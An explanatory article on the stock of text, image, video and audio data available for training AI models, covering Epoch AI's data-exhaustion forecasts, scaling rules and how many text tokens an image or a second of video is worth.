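# How much video, image and sensor data exists for training AI

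## What does it mean for human-written text to run out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned mostly from text that people wrote and posted on the public web. The supply of this text is large but grows slowly, while developers have more than doubled the size of their training datasets each year. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) that demand will catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032. Video, images, audio and sensor readings are the obvious other sources. Whether they could replace text depends on how much of them exists, how much of that developers could use, and what a model would learn from it.

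The forecast that human-written text will run out refers to the first training run large enough to use all the public human-written text worth using. That text will still be available to every developer, but anyone who wants a bigger dataset will have to find more data elsewhere. Researchers often call this limit the data wall. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses the term for the plateau that occurs when training time grows but the supply of text does not.

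### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The size of a training dataset is the number of tokens in it, and training on the same tokens again does not increase it. Our World in Data (2025) gives the example of a learner who studies 100 different bird photos and has a dataset of 100, however often they go back over them. One complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch (not to be confused with the research group of the same name).

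The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, which gives a formula that textbooks and surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) use throughout:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the best model for that budget.

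Until 2022, developers strongly favoured making models larger over training them on more text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). A team at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the number of training tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

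Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. The reason it should hold at different scales is visible in the formula that the DeepMind team fitted to a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is error that no amount of training removes. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last one shrinks as the dataset grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters by fixing the compute and finding the N that minimises L. The ratio hardly depends on compute if α and β are nearly equal, which they are in practice. With both at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 2.85 to the power 1/0.35, or about 20.

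Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives D = √(20C/6), so the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. For example, using a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the square-root relationship. On newer collections of web text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12, which also stayed steady as compute grew. That would cut the text needed at a given budget by only about a quarter, because that amount also grows with the square root of the ratio. Commercial practice changes the ratio more, and in the other direction. A small model is cheap to run for millions of customers, so developers often overtrain it, giving it far more text than is compute-optimal. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter,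 based on figures in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

### How much text there is

A technical paper with the same title as the 2024 summary describes the full method. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first posted it in 2022 and rewrote it in June 2024 with the estimates given here.

They first estimated the number of pages on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Google does not publish a figure, so they took 100 words with known frequencies in ordinary web text, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and worked back to the size of the index. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They took the length of a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The average page there holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes.

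Multiplying those central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is higher presumably because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of each input, and the ranges are lopsided. This is the raw stock, which includes text of any quality. A separate check, which adds up estimates of how much internet users write each year, gives 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes closed platforms that search engines cannot reach, so it serves as a ceiling.

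A lot of web text is junk. In filtering experiments, models did as well or better when developers threw much of it away. From two such experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% was worth keeping. The range is wide and the evidence is thin, and they admit that the field has no accepted measure of quality. A middle value of 20% leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

Repeating text then increases the effective total. A model still learns from a second and third epoch on the same text, but it learns less each time and eventually overfits, meaning it memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats overfitting as the main obstacle to reusing data. Earlier experiments had estimated that repetition could add at most 3 to 15 times the original dataset. The forecasters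 capped it at 5 times because reaching 15 times would take far more epochs than the one to four that developers usually run.

The effective stock is the raw stock after filtering, multiplied by the number of useful repetitions. Villalobos and colleagues estimate it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about a third of the 300 trillion is distinct text.

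The estimate leaves out private writing. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and adding both would delay the date by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that this text would be used, because using it would violate users' privacy on a huge scale and rival companies hold it. Commissioning new text would also be expensive. They calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

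### When demand reaches the limit

To estimate demand, the forecasters fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, slightly more than the effective stock. The data runway is the time left before datasets outgrow that stock, and in 2024 it was a little under four years.

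The past trend may not continue, so a second projection uses expected growth in compute and the square-root rule. It follows the first until about 2030, then grows more slowly as power, chips and money become limiting. Weighting the two equally gives a median date of 2028 for using all the text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used all of it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. These estimates assume compute-optimal training. If developers overtrain by a factor of 5, the median date moves up to 2027, and at a factor of 100 it would have been 2025.

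Growth in the stock of human-written text makes little difference to when it runs out. The forecasters assumed growth of between zero and 10% a year, and even that range may now overstate how fast human writing is growing. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reported that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation.

Forecasts of when text will run out have changed before. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) first expected, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They counted books, scientific papers and a similar amount of web text as high quality, about 10 trillion tokens in total. They later changed their minds because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than hand-picked collections, which made the stock five times larger, and because repeating text in training proved less harmful than they had assumed.

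The 2024 forecast has held up better so far. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the estimated stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still projected that frontier training runs might use all of it before 2030. But the estimated growth of datasets has changed. That report put it at 2.7 times a year, and Epoch AI puts it at 3.7 in its running record of published models. One of the largest datasets in the record, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, has 36 trillion tokens. From there, growth of 2.4 times a year would reach 300 trillion in the autumn of 2027, and growth of 3.7 times a year would do so around the end of 2026.

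Outsiders would struggle to tell if human-written text had run out, because several leading developers do not disclose the size of their datasets. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that human data had run out in 2024. Published figures do not support this. The big datasets of that year held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, well short of the roughly 100 trillion that remain after filtering.

Reaching the limit would not stop models from improving. Developers can generate synthetic data or use reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI says the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generated trillions of tokens of practice data from only tens of millions of tokens of human-made material. Training methods also improve every year, so models learn more from each token. Developers can also keep enlarging a model while its dataset stays fixed, which Villalobos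 and colleagues thought could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### The same calculation for other kinds of data

The text estimate is a product of a few numbers, and the same product works for photographs, hours of video or readings from a sensor:

units × tokens per unit × share kept × share permitted × repetitions

| Factor | What it measures | Public text, on the 2024 figures |
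|---|---|---|
| Units | How many pages, images or seconds exist | 250 billion web pages |
| Tokens per unit | How much text each one is worth | About 2,000 |
| Share kept | What remains without copies and poor material | About 20% (range 10–40%) |
| Share permitted | What a developer may use | 100%, by assumption |
| Repetitions | How many times over the data is worth using | About 3 (ceiling of 5) |

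The entries in the right-hand column multiply to 300 trillion tokens. The fourth is probably the weakest, because Villalobos and colleagues made no deduction for indexed pages whose owners object. The *Nature* feature *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025) reports that more and more owners are objecting, either by blocking the programs that collect pages or by rewriting their terms of use.

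For text, the second factor is mostly a matter of counting, since common tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give broadly similar results. An image has no natural length in words, so published totals for images and video depend on a judgement about how much text they are worth, called a text-token equivalent. If a second of video is worth a tenth of the assumed number of tokens, the stock of video is also a tenth of the estimate. The effect on the date when data runs out is smaller. Datasets multiply in size over time, so a stock twice as large would last less than a year longer.

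The five factors multiplied together measure how much data there is to train on, but a sixth question is whether that data teaches a model what text would have taught it. An hour of footage from a car-park camera yields plenty of tokens by any method of counting and may be free of copies and legal trouble, but it could still teach a model nothing about contract law. Only experiments that train models on one kind of data and test them on another can answer this question.

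## What totals have been published for images, video and audio?

Epoch AI has estimated the stock of non-text data four times since 2022. One estimate counts only images. The other three convert images and video into text tokens, and their totals range from slightly less than all the text on the indexed web to about nine times as much. Where the inputs are public, the estimates differ mainly in how much video they assume exists outside YouTube and how many text tokens they count for each second of video. Some of the totals also do not follow from the inputs published with them.

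### The 2022 count of images

The largest image dataset in 2022 held 3 billion pictures. Villalobos and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many pictures are on the internet, so they could predict when the largest datasets would reach that number.

The forecasters' first method was to add up the images on the largest platforms. People shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in 2015, and the forecasters guessed that this had grown to between 5 billion and 20 billion by 2022. They assumed that people share the same picture 5 to 15 times, which left 170 billion to 1 trillion new pictures a year. For YouTube, they counted each second of video as one image and treated 10% to 50% of the footage as usable, since some videos are only a still background with sound. That added 120 billion to 620 billion images a year. They then extended both figures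 back over the history of the internet, in proportion to the number of users, and got a stock of about 9.5 trillion images.

The second method used a range of 50 billion to 200 billion images a year, based on a forecast by the market research firm Rise Above Research. This gave a stock of only 1.3 trillion images. Combining the two methods produced a median of 4.4 trillion.

The published range for the combined figure is 8.1 trillion to 23 trillion, which does not include the published median. The lower end probably has the wrong exponent, because 0.81 trillion would fit both the median and the two estimates behind it. The YouTube figure is also a little high. The forecasters cite 500 hours of uploads a minute, which would yield 95 billion to 470 billion usable seconds a year, but their figures correspond to about 650 hours a minute.

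They projected that image datasets would use all of this stock by about 2046 if past growth continued, or by about 2039 if growth followed the expected increase in compute. Including the uncertainty around both dates, their headline range was 2030 to 2060. The 2046 date is hard to reproduce. Image datasets had been growing by about 22% a year, and at that rate 3 billion images would take 36 years to become 4.4 trillion, which gives 2058 even if the stock itself stopped growing. The top of the forecasters' range for growth, 31% a year, gives 2049. They noted that a few recent datasets were far above the old trend, which may have made their date earlier.

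In the summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues said they had spent less time on images than on text and that readers should treat their estimate of the image stock as a lower bound. They did not subtract poor-quality images from the total because they knew of no good way to identify them. They also did not convert images into text, so the estimate could not show whether images would relieve a shortage of text. They noted only that if models learned well from several kinds of data at once, the separate stocks would in effect become one.

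### The June 2024 conversion into tokens

In an appendix to the rewritten paper of June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues converted images and video to text tokens. They assumed that one image is worth about 30 tokens, a midpoint between estimates of about three and several hundred, and used the same figure for one second of video.

For images, the calculation that produces the published total is:

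1 trillion photos a year × 10 years × 30 tokens = 300 trillion tokens

The appendix puts the number of photos at "a couple trillion" a year, which would make the total about 600 trillion. A footnote supports the lower figure, since it assumes that the average person takes about 100 photos a year, or 800 billion for the whole world. These figures all come from the same market forecast that the 2022 paper used for its range of 50 billion to 200 billion. The 2022 paper may have counted only pictures that reach the internet, though it does not say so. The 2024 figure covers all photos taken, including the many that never leave a phone.

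This 300 trillion figure for images is a raw stock, so the proper comparison is with the 510 trillion tokens of raw text on the indexed web. The main forecast also gives 300 trillion tokens for text, but that is an effective stock.

For video, the appendix starts from YouTube. Uploads of 500 hours a minute come to 0.946 trillion seconds a year, or 9.46 trillion over ten years. To get from YouTube to the whole web, the forecasters divided by 7%, which is YouTube's share of web traffic. With their stated 30 tokens a second, the total should be:

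9.46 trillion seconds × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,050 trillion tokens

The published total of 1,350 trillion is exactly what the same calculation gives with 10 tokens a second instead of the stated 30. The appendix's intermediate figure of 100 trillion for YouTube alone also requires 10. Rounding cannot explain a factor of three that appears in both places. Most likely, an older value stayed in the calculation after the text had changed. The stated 30 does not look like a misprint, because the summary that Villalobos and colleagues published with the paper also gives 30 tokens for an image and for a second of video.

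The 7% figure matters more than the tokens. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of web traffic implies that the rest of the web holds 13 times as much video as YouTube. But the other 93% of traffic includes visits to search engines such as Google and Baidu, which people don't use to store video. In a footnote, the forecasters themselves doubted that other platforms hold more varied and useful video than YouTube. Taken literally, that would limit the useful total to about twice YouTube's own.

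Even at the published values, images and video add up to 1,650 trillion tokens, more than three times the text on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that including them would not change the forecast much. Adding them to the text makes the raw stock about four times larger, but datasets that grow 2.4 times a year would take only about 20 months longer to use it up. With the corrected video figure, the delay would be about two and a half years. Both delays are shorter than the 80% interval of their text forecast, which was six years wide.

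Another reason they left images and video out of the main model was that text seemed more likely to become the bottleneck, because images and video are easier to produce. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If each recorded for a year, they would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video, over a thousand times the appendix's estimate for the whole web. The appendix also gives a far larger raw figure for astronomy and genomics, but doesn't count it because the data is too repetitive and noisy.

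### The August 2024 estimate

Two months later, the same organisation, Epoch AI, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a much smaller stock of video. It was asking whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Data was one of four possible limits, along with power, chips and the time signals take to pass through a very large model.

The August report puts both images and seconds of video at about 10 trillion. The image figure again assumes 1 trillion photos a year for ten years. The video figure is based on an estimated 14 billion YouTube videos averaging just over ten minutes each, or 8.6 trillion seconds, close to the 9.46 trillion that the June appendix calculated from upload rates. The June appendix then divided by a 7% traffic share to estimate all online video, whereas the August report uses that share to argue that the web as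 a whole probably does not hold much more video than YouTube. As a result, the organisation's estimate of the world's online video fell from about 135 trillion seconds to about 10 trillion within two months.

The August position seems the better of the two for public video, though it may be too low. YouTube's 7% share of traffic is weak evidence of how much of the video it has, whether that is most of it or only 7%.

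The August report also uses 22 tokens for each image and each second of video. The central calculation is therefore:

(10 trillion images + 10 trillion seconds) × 22 tokens = 440 trillion tokens

The report rounds this to 400 trillion tokens and compares it with about 500 trillion tokens of text. Adding the unrounded 440 trillion to the text gives 940 trillion, which is 1.9 times the text alone. However, the summary says images and video could plausibly triple the data, and the main text suggests that each might contribute as much as text does. At 220 trillion tokens each, they contribute less than half as much. Tripling the data would require each image or second of video to be worth about 50 tokens.

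The same problem affects the report's estimate that adding images and video would allow training runs ten times larger. Compute grows with the square of the data, so three times the data would allow nine times the compute, which is close to ten. But 1.9 times the data would allow only about 3.5 times the compute. The larger figures may come from the report's simulation, which draws on ranges with long upper tails, but the worked example does not support them.

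Audio adds little to the total. The Podcast Index, a public directory, lists 143 million episodes, or about 340 billion seconds at 40 minutes each, and Spotify's 100 million songs add 24 billion. The report puts the public total at 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds. Compression software can store a second of sound in under 1,500 bits, and a text token carries up to 16 bits, so a second of audio counts as just under 100 tokens. The published total is therefore 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. The podcasts and songs alone would make about 35 trillion.

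The rates for audio and video are hard to reconcile. The report leaves the soundtracks of videos out of its audio total to avoid counting sound twice, so a second of podcast counts as nearly 100 tokens, while a second of video with its soundtrack counts as 22. At 22 tokens per second, the audio total would fall to between 11 trillion and 22 trillion tokens.

Transcribing speech adds even less. The report multiplies 30 million podcasts by 10 minutes each and 3 tokens a second, and gets 2.7 billion tokens. The correct product is 54 billion, which is still about 0.01% of the text on the web.

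### How the August report reaches 20 quadrillion

The August report gives a range for 2030 of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion (20,000 trillion) effective tokens. Epoch AI uses an illustrative high-end case to show how the top of that range is possible. The middle column below follows that case, and the right-hand column applies the same steps to the report's central inputs.

| Step | High-end case | Central inputs |
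|---|---|---|
| Text today | 2,000 trillion tokens | 500 trillion tokens |
| Images and seconds of video today | 40 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Tokens for each | 100 | 22 |
| Text, images and video together | 6,000 trillion | 940 trillion |
| Growth by 2030 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| Share kept after filtering | 20% | 20% |
| Repetitions | × 10 | × 5 |
| Effective tokens in 2030 | 24,000 trillion | 1,410 trillion |

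Multiplying the high-end estimates produces 24 quadrillion, which the report gives as about 20 quadrillion. This product is 17 times the central result. A larger starting stock accounts for a factor of about six, and faster growth and more repetition account for the rest.

Multiplying by ten for repetition is the least convincing step, because it counts the tenth pass through the data as worth as much as the first. The forecast for text capped the total benefit of repetition at a factor of five. Doubling by 2030 is also faster than the report's forecast of 50% growth for text. With 50% growth and a factor of five for repetition, the high-end stock would yield 9 quadrillion effective tokens.

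The low end of the range has received less attention, but it matters as much for planning. At 400 trillion, it is below the report's central figure for text alone. In the pessimistic cases, there is less usable text than expected, and images, video and audio together do not make up the shortfall.

Elsewhere the report gives the range as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, and the more familiar 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion looks like a rounded version of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute in FLOP is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. The report says its range would allow training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which matches 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion tokens. Starting from 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion would give 5 × 10^28 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP.

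### Later estimates and uses

Epoch AI raised the figure again in its 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, which says that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. The estimate uses assumptions based on existing tokenisation schemes, but the report does not list the inputs. Two calculations give roughly that number. The first keeps the 20 trillion images and seconds from August 2024 and counts each as about 225 tokens, which is within the range that image tokenisers of the time used. The second takes the June 2024 inputs and applies the stated 30 tokens a second correctly, which makes the total 9.5 times the text alone. The first calculation measures how many tokens a model would process, but a model might learn less from 225 tokens of an image than from 225 tokens of text. The report says the benefit depends on the extra data improving valuable abilities about as much as text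 does.

Researchers still use the June 2024 figure for video. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) cites 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, "about 2.6 times the indexed web", as a reason to train language models on video without captions. The multiple is correct for the published total, but it would be about 8 with the 30 tokens a second stated in the appendix, and about 0.4 with the August 2024 inputs.

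In their own experiment, Hwang and colleagues sampled one frame every five seconds and turned each into about 576 visual tokens, or about 115 for every second of footage. That is more than ten times the rate behind the total they cite. This weakens the claim that video is known to be a larger source than text, but it doesn't affect their experimental results, which do not depend on how much video exists.

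None of the estimates shows a deduction for material whose owners object to its use, and only the August 2024 projection to 2030 removes poor-quality data.

| Estimate | Inputs | Published total | Recalculated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022, images | Pictures on social media, seconds of YouTube video, a market forecast | 4.4 trillion images | Median falls outside the published range | Any conversion into text; quality |
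| Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024, images | 1 trillion photos a year for 10 years, 30 tokens each | 300 trillion tokens | 600 trillion at 2 trillion photos a year | Duplicates; quality; whether photos are public |
| Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024, video | 10 years of YouTube uploads ÷ 7%, 30 tokens a second | 1,350 trillion tokens | 4,050 trillion | Duplicates; quality |
| Epoch AI, August 2024, images and video | 10 trillion images, 10 trillion seconds, 22 tokens each | About 400 trillion tokens | 440 trillion | Most video outside YouTube; whether photos are public |
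| Epoch AI, August 2024, audio | 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds, under 100 tokens each | 50–100 trillion tokens | About 35 trillion from the podcasts and songs listed | Soundtracks of videos; private recordings |
| Epoch AI, August 2024, all data by 2030 | Stocks of text, images and video, with growth, filtering and repetition | 400–20,000 trillion effective tokens | 450–23,000 trillion; about 1,400 trillion from central inputs | Synthetic data; scientific data |
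| Epoch AI, 2025, all public data | Not listed | 10 times the existing stock or more | Needs about 225 tokens per unit on the August 2024 counts | A breakdown by type of data |

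## How many text tokens is an image or a second of video worth?

Published figures for a second of video run from about 2 text tokens to 125,000. The lowest figures are based on the number of words someone could speak in that second, and the highest on the number of pieces a program needs to rebuild the picture. Epoch AI uses a range of 2 to 290 tokens for an image or a second of video, with a central value of 22, and calls this an extremely rough guess. This conversion rate is the most uncertain number in the calculation. If there are 10 trillion seconds of video online, they are worth about 6% as much as the text on the indexed web at 3 tokens a second, and about 2,500 times as much at 125,000 tokens a second.

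### How a visual tokenizer works

A text tokenizer looks up fragments of words in a fixed vocabulary. Images contain no such fragments, so a visual tokenizer first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches. A neural network called the encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its contents. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model for robots and vehicles whose encoder takes patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one token covering 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 256 tokens, and a video frame of 1280 by 704 pixels becomes 880.

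Some models process these vectors directly, as continuous tokens. Others use discrete tokens, made by rounding each vector to the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of allowed vectors, and keeping only that entry's number. A model can then handle images as it handles text, by predicting the next number in a sequence. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes both kinds of tokenizer, which NVIDIA released with its first Cosmos models. The discrete tokenizer represents each position with six numbers, three with 8 possible values and three with 5. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 combinations, about the number of entries in a typical text vocabulary.

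*LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, recovers some of the detail lost in rounding by adding a second codebook entry for what the first one missed, then another for what still remains. The model adds together the entries for each position in the image and processes them in a single step, so they can be counted as one token or several, depending on the convention.

Meituan's team also gives a standard for judging a set of visual tokens z that stands in for an image I:

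P(A | z, Q) ≈ P(A | I, Q)

For any question about an image, each possible answer should be about as likely given the image's tokens as given the image itself. Text tokenizers easily meet the same standard for text because they can restore the original almost perfectly. Visual tokenizers meet it for only some questions, so the number of tokens an image needs depends on what people want to ask about it.

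A model that answers questions about videos usually processes a sample of frames as separate images, often one per second. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *VidToC* that a one-minute video sampled at that rate produces over 10,000 tokens with a standard encoder. In their own tests, they used at most 32 frames per video, which would be about one frame every two minutes for an hour-long recording.

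A model that generates video has to reproduce motion, so its tokenizer processes every frame and compresses neighbouring frames together. The first Cosmos models use 3,520 tokens for every eight frames of 1280 by 704 pixels, or 10,560 for a second of video at 24 frames a second. Cosmos 3 compresses only four frames together, but each of its tokens covers four times the area, so a second of the same video takes 5,280 tokens.

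Stronger compression makes the rebuilt picture worse. NVIDIA tested continuous tokenizers on the same set of videos and found that the strongest compression setting used an eighth as many tokens as the weakest, but the squared error in the rebuilt frames was about 3.3 times as large. The company's discrete tokenizer with the strongest compression sometimes distorted the video so much that NVIDIA trained a separate model to repair the output.

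### The number of tokens a model processes

The most direct way to compare an image with text is to count the tokens each takes up in a model. Epoch AI collected several such counts in 2024. Meta's Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image. OpenAI charged for 255 text tokens to process an image of that size with GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues (2023) encoded images well with 256 tokens each, and Yu and colleagues (2024) needed only 32 for a 256-by-256-pixel image.

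Tokens from codebooks of different sizes do not hold the same amount of information. Choosing one entry out of 2^n conveys at most n bits, and a typical text vocabulary has about 2^16 entries. The 2023 tokenizer had a codebook of 2^18 entries and the 2024 one had 2^11, so Epoch AI scaled each count by the ratio of bits:

256 × 18/16 = 288 text tokens

32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

The first result, rounded to 290, is the top of Epoch AI's range, and the second is its central value. Chameleon's 1,024 is well above that range. Epoch AI considered it the most straightforward comparison but set it aside because the other evidence supported lower numbers.

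The adjustment makes sense only for discrete tokens, because continuous ones have no codebook. In NVIDIA's first Cosmos diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, each continuous token holds 64 numbers and could in principle carry far more than the 16 bits of a text token.

A bigger problem with the figure of 22 is image size. The 32-token result is for a thumbnail-sized image. A frame of 1280 by 704 pixels has nearly 14 times the area, and if the number of tokens grew in proportion, 22 would become about 300. It may well grow more slowly, since much of what a sharper photo adds is texture. But distant road signs and text in screenshots are legible only at high resolution, and a model will need the extra tokens to learn from them.

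Token counts in more recent models vary mostly with the model's purpose. VideoChat-Flash, an open model that answers questions about long videos, is at the low end, with 16 tokens per frame. *One Token per Highly Selective Frame* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses this model as the starting point for its experiments.

| Model or experiment | Tokens | Tokens per second of video |
|---|---|---|
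| VideoChat-Flash, answering questions | 16 per frame | 16 at one frame a second |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2026, training on raw video | 576 per frame | 115 at one frame every five seconds |
| Xiao and colleagues, standard encoder | Over 160 per frame | Over 160 at one frame a second |
| *Cosmos 3*, understanding video | 880 per frame of 1280 × 704 | 880 at one frame a second |
| *Cosmos 3*, generating video | 880 per four frames of 1280 × 704 | 5,280 at 24 frames a second |
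| First Cosmos models, generating video | 3,520 per eight frames of 1280 × 704 | 10,560 at 24 frames a second |

Epoch AI expected tokenizers to need fewer tokens as they improved. VideoChat-Flash's use of 16 tokens is consistent with that for answering questions. Generating video still takes thousands of tokens a second, hundreds of times Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Captions and speech

Another approach is to ask how much an image tells a model about the text that goes with it. Henighan and colleagues (2020) did this by comparing a model's average error in predicting a caption with and without the image:

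information gained = L(text) − L(text | image)

An image of 32 by 32 pixels was equivalent to two or three words, or 2 to 4 tokens. Epoch AI's range takes its lower bound of 2 from this result.

The estimate is low because the images were the size of a desktop icon and because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. If someone captions a photo "our new kitchen", anything it shows about how a tap works is not counted. But this is the only measure here that directly tests whether an image helps a model with language, which is what matters for replacing text.

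For video with a soundtrack, the rate of speech gives a similar number. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, which is 2.1 to 3.3 tokens a second at 0.8 words per token. Villalobos and colleagues put the maximum at 4 or 5 tokens a second. They also say that nearly all the useful information in videos may be in the spoken words, in which case their own figure of 30 tokens a second would be far too high.

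Epoch AI's speech estimate has a wider range, from 2 to 13 tokens a second. The upper end assumes ten words a second, about four times as fast as people normally talk.

Speech rate is a reasonable guide for lectures and interviews, but it counts zero tokens for silent footage and misses whatever a cook or a mechanic demonstrates without describing. Even for sound alone, models use more tokens than a transcript would. Cosmos 3 converts 48,000 sound samples a second into 25 tokens, one for every 1,920 samples. LongCat-Next uses 12.5 positions a second. These tokens also have to capture tone of voice and background noise, which a transcript leaves out.

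### Compressed bytes

Converting by file size gives by far the largest equivalents. Epoch AI puts a typical high-resolution photo at 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video at 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second. At 4 bytes per text token, the photo is worth 500,000 tokens, the length of four novels, and a second of video is worth about 69,000. A photo would then be worth about seven seconds of video, although Epoch AI gives an image and a second of video the same central value of 22 tokens.

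The best-known argument from bytes is by Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it in 2024. LeCun compared what a language model reads with what a small child sees. A large model of the time had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which at 2 bytes each is 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. At LeCun's estimate of 10 bytes a second per fibre, the child has received:

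16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is more than 50 times the text. LeCun concluded that a system trained on text alone misses most of what people learn from.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumed data rate, and at one byte a second per fibre it would be about six. Language models are also trained on more text now, and the original estimate for the child is 16 times as much data as the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. Even if the ratio were exactly right, it would compare only how much data the child and the model receive, not how much either learns from it.

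Bytes overstate what a model can learn because a video file records everything needed to reproduce the picture, and most of that is detail with no lasting value, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree or the random speckle of a camera sensor in poor light. File size also depends on the format. Uncompressed video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames a second takes 66 megabytes a second, about 240 times as much as the compressed file, but nobody would expect a model to learn 240 times as much from it. Partly for this reason, Villalobos and colleagues measured data in tokens rather than bytes.

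Compression software removes only some of the repetition between frames. A camera fixed on a street for an hour keeps producing new bytes as the light changes and cars pass, long after a model has learned what the street looks like. NVIDIA noticed a related effect when it trained the first Cosmos models on images and video together. The error fell more slowly on video than on still images, which the company attributed to the similarity between neighbouring frames.

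LeCun replies to this objection that models need repetition. A model that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs clues in the remaining parts, and video is full of them. This is a good reason to think that a model can learn from video how the physical world behaves. But the number of bytes is still a poor measure of how much it can learn, because the thousandth hour of similar footage takes up as much space as the first and offers far fewer new regularities.

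### Two counts for 20 million hours of video

When NVIDIA announced its first Cosmos models in January 2025, its vice president of research, Liu, wrote in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available* that they had trained on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of video. That is about 18 times the number of text tokens on the indexed web. NVIDIA's developer website describes the 9,000 trillion tokens as including the 20 million hours, so the total might cover other data too. The technical paper confirms that NVIDIA collected about 20 million hours of video, at resolutions from 720p to 4K.

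Twenty million hours is 72 billion seconds, so the company's count works out to 125,000 tokens a second. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens a second, the same video is worth 1.6 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the text Alibaba used for Qwen3. The two counts differ by a factor of about 5,700.

NVIDIA's number is easy to reproduce by assuming that its tokenizer ran over the entire collection. The independent analyst Thompson (2025), in *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, assumed video of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second, with one token for every 8 by 8 pixels and every eight frames:

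(1920 ÷ 8) × (1080 ÷ 8) × (30 ÷ 8) = 121,500 tokens a second

Over 72 billion seconds, this comes to about 8,750 trillion tokens, which is close to NVIDIA's figure. NVIDIA has not confirmed that it calculated the figure this way.

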